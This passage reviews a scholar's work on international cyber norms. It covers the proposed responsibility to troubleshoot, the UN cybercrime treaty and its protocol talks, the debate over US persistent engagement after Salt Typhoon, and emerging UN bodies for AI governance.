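The obvious remedy is a prohibition regime, a set of international rules that ban a kind of conduct, like those against genocide or chemical weapons. Raymond saw the beginnings of one in cyberspace:

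- The **Budapest Convention** commits its members to align their laws on computer crime and to cooperate in good faith on investigations. Only 47 states, mostly rich democracies, had ratified it when he wrote.
- The **GGE reports** began to clarify how the law of armed conflict applies.
- In a **2015 agreement**, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. Reports of Chinese intrusions continued, but Raymond thought that the promise at least gave critics something to hold Beijing to.

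He doubted that states would go much further. Bans usually depend on moral revulsion, and many cyberattacks are unlikely to provoke much because they hurt companies first, through a chain of events that few voters or officials understand. Some governments consider it part of their job to help national firms through espionage. Security agencies want to keep malicious code for their own use, and many companies would rather not admit to breaches of their systems.

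A treaty would bind only states, though private companies own most of the infrastructure. It could also swamp governments with requests for legal help. If states ignored the treaty, violators could cite that neglect as proof that nobody really objected to the conduct.

Raymond's best argument is that a ban would fall short "even in a world of angels", where everyone obeyed it, because people with good intentions also break things on a complex network that anyone may build on. This is convincing, and it doesn't depend on his pessimism about bans.

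### The duty and who owes it

The responsibility to troubleshoot (R2T) is a proposed norm that all relevant actors should help in good faith to resolve threats to the internet's stability and interoperability. Raymond would apply it to states, international organizations, technology firms, large commercial users and relevant civil society groups. Katagiri's later paper, *Why international law and norms do little in preventing non-state cyber attacks* (2021), argues that existing rules fail mainly because they neglect individual hackers and technology firms. R2T partly answers this objection because it would cover the firms, but it would do little about criminals who have no reputation to lose.

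Raymond's view of the internet as a set of nested clubs offers two possible grounds for the duty. One is reciprocity, where each club avoids disrupting the others and expects the same in return. The other is membership in the largest club, that of all internet users, whose members owe the duty to one another. Raymond thinks reciprocity will persuade more people, since few feel much loyalty to humanity at large, but he thinks common membership fits better with human rights. A government or company can accept either ground, because the duty is the same.

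Under the responsibility to troubleshoot (R2T), actors would at first treat every disruption as unintended. Raymond argues that this presumption of innocence makes hostility and escalation less likely. He adds that it also makes a refusal to help fix a fault informative, because outsiders then have reason to suspect that the actor caused or welcomed the fault, and its reputation suffers.

The responsibility to troubleshoot is a clever way around the problem of attribution, because repairs can begin before anyone knows who was behind an attack. But a refusal to help is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. A poor country's response team may fail to answer because it has too few staff, and an intelligence agency may refuse so as not to reveal what it knows. A guilty government can also avoid suspicion by cooperating politely but slowly.

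The name alludes to the responsibility to protect (R2P), the principle that states must protect their own people from genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that other states should help them or, if they fail, step in. Raymond calls the comparison imperfect and uses it mainly to show the differences:

| | Responsibility to protect | Responsibility to troubleshoot |
|---|---|---|
| **Who bears it** | States, individually and together | States, firms and other organizations |
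| **Who benefits** | First of all, a state's own people | Users everywhere, citizens or not |
| **Means** | Peaceful if possible, force as a last resort | Peaceful cooperation only |

Excluding force from the proposal makes sense. Raymond doubts that any cyberattack would be grave enough to meet R2P's standard, and an attack that did meet it would already trigger the UN Charter's rules on self-defence and collective security. Borrowing R2P's name may still hurt the proposal more than it helps, because many governments have distrusted R2P since NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011.

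The core idea of R2T wasn't new either. In 2011 the lawyer Duncan Hollis proposed an "e-SOS", a duty to assist victims of severe cyber threats, modelled on the duty to answer distress calls at sea. Raymond acknowledges the similarity in a note. He adds the grounding in clubs and also considers the side effects of ordinary policy, which may never be serious enough for a distress call.

### The machinery

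Raymond proposes building on computer security incident response teams, the specialists who contain and repair breaches for a company, university or country. A global association called FIRST has helped coordinate them since 1990, but it had few members in Africa and the Middle East when he wrote. He recommends more training, new teams where they are scarce, and outreach to companies that have never dealt with a response team. The 2015 GGE had already asked states not to attack each other's official teams or use their own teams to do harm, and Raymond hoped this would develop into protected status for the teams under international law.

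He would add a global clearinghouse to send out notice of disruptions and put victims in touch with trustworthy groups able and willing to help.

Troubleshooting is hard to fund because everyone benefits from a stable network whether or not they help to maintain it. Raymond doesn't discuss free riding by name, but his example of Heartbleed illustrates it. This flaw in widely used encryption software went unnoticed partly because the project had too little funding, and large technology firms agreed to fund it only after the flaw became public in 2014. He recommends a mix of public and private money, held at arm's length so that funders can't steer the work. He doesn't say how much anyone should pay or what would happen to those who paid nothing.

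Repairs can also expose private information. To dismantle a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, responders may have to examine infected computers whose owners don't know about the infection. Raymond therefore pairs R2T with a "responsibility while troubleshooting" to protect sensitive data and keep police and security agencies from gaining excessive powers. He takes the idea from Brazil, which had proposed similar limits on R2P.

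On enforcement, Raymond replies that a norm can do good even when many actors fall short of it, because it lets others criticize them. He wants to start with non-binding statements, which are easy to negotiate and revise and are open to companies. The risk is that states never move on to anything firmer. In *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules*, Mačák complains that states avoid making law for cyberspace and rely on vaguer norms instead. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) likewise find that states haven't embraced formal cooperation, despite increasingly sophisticated attacks.

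### How it would have worked in 2008

Raymond mentions the YouTube outage only in passing. Applying his proposal to it, step by step, is an illustration and not his own analysis.

Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and traffic follows the most specific announcement. To block YouTube in Pakistan, Pakistan Telecom announced a dead-end route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked to PCCW, Pakistan Telecom's carrier in Hong Kong, which passed it on to networks around the world. YouTube's engineers began to counter it with their own announcements after about 80 minutes, and PCCW withdrew the false route after a little over two hours.

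Under R2T, the response might have gone like this:

1. YouTube reports the fault to the clearinghouse, which alerts Pakistan Telecom and PCCW and finds a response team that can reach them both.
2. Everyone treats the outage as a mistake, and nobody accuses Pakistan of attacking an American company.
3. Pakistan Telecom withdraws the announcement and PCCW filters it out. Pakistan may keep its domestic block, because the duty concerns harm to outsiders.
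4. If Pakistan Telecom refuses, other operators and governments can treat the refusal as a sign of bad faith and criticize it publicly.
5. FIRST circulates advice on filtering false routes. Privacy is a minor concern, since the engineers need routing data and not anyone's messages.

The GGE's norms on assistance would have helped little because they cover malicious acts against critical infrastructure, and this was an accident involving a video site. But the engineers fixed the fault in an afternoon without R2T. In *Internet Security and Networked Governance in International Relations*, Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis studied routing security and the response to a large botnet called Conficker, and found that such voluntary cooperation was common. R2T would add most where goodwill or competence is missing, but its lack of enforcement would also matter most in those cases.

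### What exists now

Nobody has adopted R2T under that name, though parts of it have appeared elsewhere. In 2018, 34 technology companies signed an accord meant to curb the worst state behaviour online and improve network security. Raymond and Josie Smith called the accord worthwhile on the University of Oklahoma's *The Cyber Governance Blog*. In 2019, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which the Dutch government helped to establish, listed four principles, including a "requirement to act" that is close to the duty Raymond proposed.

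In May 2024 the UN opened a directory where governments list diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can contact during an incident. It does part of what Raymond wanted from a clearinghouse, but it connects only governments, and listed officials have no binding duty to help. In 2025 the second of the UN's open working groups issued its final report. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, the report confirmed the 11 norms of 2015 and the application of international law, and it established a Global Mechanism for regular talks. The Mechanism is permanent, so governments no longer have to agree on a new group every few years.

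That is progress on procedure, which Raymond thinks should come first, but progress on the content of the rules is slower. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, expected states in 2026 to remain reluctant to clarify how the main rules of armed conflict apply to cyber operations.

### Defence or persistent engagement

Since 2018 the US military has followed a strategy of persistent engagement, often working inside foreign networks to stop attacks at the source. Raymond has been wary of it for years, and subtitled a 2018 article on cyber conflict "Avoiding Pyrrhic Victory", meaning a victory whose losses outweigh its gains. In the 2023 chapter he argues that cars, power grids and medical devices are being connected to the same networks that armies attack, so an operation is increasingly likely to damage something its planners never considered. The worst possibility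 is interference with the systems that control nuclear weapons. He therefore urges "extreme caution" about offensive operations.

Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign that the US government attributes to China, intensified the disagreement. Hackers spent more than a year inside major American telephone companies before anyone noticed. The Strategist's *Chinese cyber skirmishes in the Indo-Pacific show emerging patterns of conflict* reports an FBI assessment from August 2025 that the campaign had reached dozens of countries. Many in Washington wanted to retaliate more forcefully. Raymond and Typhaine Joffe called this the wrong lesson in The Strategist's *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response* (2025).

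They accept that cyber operations seldom lead to war and that American restraint wouldn't soon change China's behaviour. But the United States breaks into similar systems in China and elsewhere, and they worry that the more it does so, the easier it becomes for other governments to regard large intrusions as acceptable. They would put the effort into defence instead, through more public research, binding security standards for telephone companies, and a review of software firms' legal protection from liability for insecure products.

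Goldman, who led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision, makes the opposing case. In her account, restraint helped create the permissive norm that already exists. Russia and China stole secrets and interfered in elections for a decade, and democracies responded late, with sanctions and indictments too weak to stop them. Each intrusion was too small to justify a major response, but the gains added up. She expects better norms to emerge from practice, as the United States and its allies contest bad behaviour every day and diplomats later write down the limits that result. She also wants the UN talks to continue.

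Raymond and Goldman agree that practice creates norms. They disagree about whether adversaries learn that some conduct is off limits, or that nothing is, when the United States fights back. The record doesn't settle the question. Chinese theft flourished before 2018, which is awkward for advocates of restraint, although American agencies were also spying heavily in those years. Goldman, in turn, has to explain why Salt Typhoon came after six years of persistent engagement.

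The case for defence doesn't depend on a theory of norms. Salt Typhoon's hackers exploited old, unpatched equipment, some of it without multi-factor authentication, and the companies should have fixed it. War on the Rocks also recommends resilience and better incident response against this kind of espionage, but treats Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to prepare for sabotage, as a separate problem. Offence can also help. Lawfare cites the action against Zservers, a hosting service for criminals, as a case where hacking usefully supplemented sanctions and seizures.

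American policy has since moved further from Raymond's advice. CFR's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* describes the current approach as more offence and less defence, and argues that cyber operations can't stop Beijing's campaigns or even reduce them much.

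## The contest over who writes technology rules, and AI

### Authoritarian multilateralism

In December 2019 Raymond and Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity researcher then at the think tank New America, published *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution* in the Washington Post. They argued that Russia and China had become skilled at multilateral diplomacy, and they called the result "authoritarian multilateralism", meaning the use of supposedly liberal institutions to promote illiberal aims. They also argued that any government can learn the rules of diplomacy, whereas many scholars had assumed that multilateral diplomacy favours liberal democracies because it grew up alongside them.

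Raymond and Sherman developed the idea into a 2023 journal article, *Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex*, whose subtitle refers to a "double transformation" of diplomatic practice. The newspaper article describes two changes that fit the phrase. Authoritarian governments have turned multilateral diplomacy to new purposes. This has made possible the second change, in which they are using that diplomacy to move decisions about cyberspace into forums where all states take part and the majority may favour state control.

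Raymond presented early versions of the article under the title "Rule-Making as Power Politics". Procedure is an instrument of power because the choice of forum determines who takes part and how much agreement a proposal needs. For example, Russia and China built support for the rival working group by complaining that the GGE was not inclusive enough. Democracies could hardly object to openness, and the larger group gave Russia and China more potential allies.

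Sherman and Raymond acknowledge other reasons for this success. Edward Snowden's revelations had damaged American credibility, disinformation and ransomware had made an open internet less attractive, and the United States had scaled back its diplomacy. These changes might explain the votes even if Russian and Chinese technique had not improved.

The same Russian diplomats who succeeded at the UN on cybercrime failed to get a treaty on information security, which would have covered states' own conduct. According to Lawfare, most UN members opposed that treaty, arguing that existing law already applied, that technology was moving too fast for treaty-making, and that Russia and China wouldn't comply anyway. Governments also had decades of experience with cybercrime law and nothing comparable on information security. The difference in outcomes suggests that procedural skill works best when other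 governments already have some reason to want a proposal.

The label may also exaggerate how united these governments are. *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy?* studies the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional body that includes Russia and China. It finds that scholars have paid too little attention to conflicts among autocracies and have overestimated how successfully these states have exported repressive rules.

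### The UN cybercrime treaty

Russia helped prepare the 2001 Budapest Convention on computer crime but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it. Russia presented its own draft convention at a forum for intelligence chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016 and brought a version to the UN in 2017, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* notes that India, Brazil and Nigeria, three of the world's largest democracies, voted with Russia and China on a cybercrime resolution in 2018.

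On November 18, 2019, a UN committee approved a Russian resolution to start work on a treaty, by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. The UN counts only votes for and against, so the resolution passed with the support of fewer than half the members. Under the GGE's rules, one objection would have stopped it. The full General Assembly approved it on December 27, as Hakmeh and Peters (2020) reported.

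Sherman and Raymond saw that if the losing democracies joined the drafting, they would lend legitimacy to a process they had opposed, but if they boycotted it, Russia and its allies would write the text. The democracies joined, and procedure then worked in their favour too. In 2021 the General Assembly decided that the drafting committee would need a two-thirds majority whenever it couldn't reach consensus, so Russia could no longer win with 88 votes to 58. Russia had asked for a treaty against "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", but got one that mainly covers offences such as hacking and fraud. Even the treaty's long title is a compromise, according to Just Security, because Russia objected to the word "cybercrime".

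Raymond and Sherman published "Russia's UN Cyber Treaty is a Warning for the Future of the Internet" on the website Binding Hook in October 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the treaty's text but before the General Assembly voted on it. The treaty gives them grounds for concern. Each party must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time and preserve it for at least 90 days to help foreign investigators, though it need not record everyone's traffic. Cooperation also extends well beyond computer crime, and Lawfare calls the treaty essentially a global agreement on legal assistance for all crimes. A government that punishes dissent as a serious crime could use the treaty to ask other governments for evidence, although they may refuse requests that amount to political persecution.

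The treaty's supporters are responding to a real problem. At the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that an offender, a victim and the relevant data are often in three different countries (*Cybercrime Convention 'a Promise'*). The treaty gives prosecutors a way to obtain that data. It is also the first treaty to make sharing intimate images without consent a crime, and it promises help to countries with little capacity to investigate. Many developing countries backed the Russian initiative because their regions lacked international rules on cybercrime, according to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*. That is a good reason to want a treaty, and a country could vote for Russia's resolution on those grounds without sharing Russia's view of the internet.

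The list of signatories supports that reading. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, and 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by December 4, 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States has not signed. Only three countries have ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

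Those three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three rejected the clause that lets the International Court of Justice settle disputes, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Just Security had suggested that other countries might use this clause to bring Russia before the court. Russia also plans to ratify with reservations, so it may well opt out too. The database also shows that Qatar rejected three articles on sexual offences, including the one on intimate images that Guterres had praised.

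The current disputes are again about procedure. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments disagreed about how long outside groups could keep their accreditation, when those groups could speak, and whether anyone could refer to the situation in a particular country. A ban on naming countries would let a human rights group attend but prevent it from presenting most of its evidence.

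Meanwhile, governments are discussing a protocol to the convention, an additional treaty that would add new crimes. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, statements about history and the criminal use of AI. China wants to criminalize the deliberate spread of false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof of a gap in existing law, and Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention can already apply to crimes committed with AI. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States considers the talks premature because the convention has not yet been tested. The next meeting is in January 2027. If Russia obtains through a protocol what it failed to get in the convention, Raymond and Sherman's warning will look much stronger.

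### Regulatory statecraft

Raymond's newer project, still in progress, starts from the idea that great powers also compete through how they regulate technology, which he calls regulatory statecraft. His curriculum vitae on the University of Oklahoma site, which runs to late 2025, lists a paper with Jen Spindel that they presented at three conferences between 2022 and 2024, a talk in Zurich in December 2023, and a proposal to the US National Science Foundation that was still in preparation. A related paper with Jarrod Hayes, presented in 2023, was about technology governance as a place where states shape international order.

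Regulatory statecraft would extend Raymond's work beyond diplomacy, since a government with a large market can affect foreign companies through domestic law without a UN majority. The EU's AI Act and China's rules on chatbots are possible examples, though this is an inference from the concept and not Raymond's own analysis. Almost any law on technology helps some foreign companies and hurts others, and the EU says it regulates AI to protect safety and fundamental rights. The project will need a test that separates competition with rivals from ordinary regulation that happens to affect them, or the concept will cover nearly every technology law.

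### What Raymond has done on AI

Raymond has published very little about AI. His curriculum vitae lists no finished publication on the subject, and the 2020 essay on cyber norms mentions it only in passing.

On December 4, 2023, Raymond gave a keynote in Geneva called "Beyond Code: The Battle for Influence in AI's Global Rulebook", at a workshop on fragmented AI governance. The event page, Geneva Graduate Institute's *Beyond Code*, lists Roxana Radu of Oxford as the other speaker and acknowledges support from the US Mission in Geneva. The organisers describe powerful actors trying to shape AI rules to suit their own interests, but their description doesn't establish what Raymond argued.

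The most developed project concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Raymond has written a paper with Katerina Tsetsura, H.M. Murtuza and Typhaine Joffe that compares how the G7 countries and the EU regulate harm from deepfakes in crises. As of late 2025, a journal had asked for revisions. Raymond also helped lead a deepfake project at Oklahoma in 2024 and 2025 with a $20,000 university grant. A $300,000 proposal reached the final round but did not receive funding.

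Raymond is also one of the senior staff named on a $500,000 grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, for an Oklahoma centre on creativity and authenticity in AI cultural production. Raymond's curriculum vitae dates the grant from 2025 to 2028. The NEH cancelled more than a thousand grants in April 2025. This one still appears on the curriculum vitae, which was written after the cancellations, but that doesn't confirm that the agency is paying it. The emerging-technologies centre that Raymond co-directs lists AI, biotechnology and quantum technology among its subjects.

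The general theory of rule-making supplies questions to ask about any new institution, though none of this amounts to a theory of AI governance.

### The UN's dialogue on AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The following analysis applies the theory's questions to the Dialogue and is not Raymond's own.

Every UN member can take part, including countries with little or no AI industry. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that civil society was also present in Geneva that week. But the UN then launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. An open letter criticized the commission for having no members from civil society or academia. Neither body can make binding rules, so exclusion from either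 matters less than exclusion from the cybercrime treaty's conference would.

The Dialogue is a place to talk, and one official from a standards organization thought a treaty before the next session in 2027 would be difficult. Governments that are good at procedure will therefore get more from working elsewhere, as China already does. In March 2025 the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, adopted a standard for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a working test system, and a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines has Chinese leadership. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. China's work there looks like the procedural competence Raymond describes, which is open to anyone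 willing to attend the meetings.

Governments can agree that AI should be "safe" without agreeing on what that means, much as they agreed that international law applied in cyberspace without settling what it required. Someone then has to interpret the word by choosing tests for it. The people who design a benchmark may do more to define safety than the diplomats who endorsed the word. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel could also influence how rules are interpreted, since governments will argue over what its evidence implies.

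AI differs from the internet in ways that may limit how far Raymond's conclusions apply to it. Networks largely have to follow internet standards, because one that ignores them can't exchange traffic with the rest, but a company that ignores an ITU benchmark can still sell its model. Philippe Metzger, who heads another standards body, says that following standards brings credibility, access to markets and easier financing, but these are weaker incentives than the need to connect. Engineers also had years to build the internet's institutions before most governments took an interest, and AI has had no such period.

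The biggest difference is that a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and a UN majority has little power over them. Russia's vote in 2019 mattered because cooperation against cybercrime needs many governments to take part. A similar vote on AI could produce a text that the United States ignored. Authoritarian multilateralism may therefore have more effect on how governments punish the use of AI, which the Russian and Chinese proposals for the cybercrime protocol address, than on how companies build it.

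The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a regime complex like the one in cyberspace, rather than a single institution, would govern AI. The reasons were that AI raises several different problems at once, each problem needs a different group of participants, and governments can start with voluntary agreements where treaties are out of reach. The prediction looks right so far, as the Dialogue, the commission, the scientific panel, the ITU's groups and the cybercrime protocol all deal with parts of the subject.

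Carnegie Endowment also warns that governments may shop around for the forum that suits them or set up rivals to existing bodies, and it calls cyberspace a cautionary tale. For Raymond and Sherman, such manoeuvring is central to how authoritarian states compete. Carnegie wants governments to negotiate shared principles from the start, while Raymond and DeNardis advised the internet's quarrelling parties to agree on procedure first. Starting with procedure seems better when the parties disagree this much, though the deadlock over the cybercrime treaty's own rules is a reason not to expect quick agreement.
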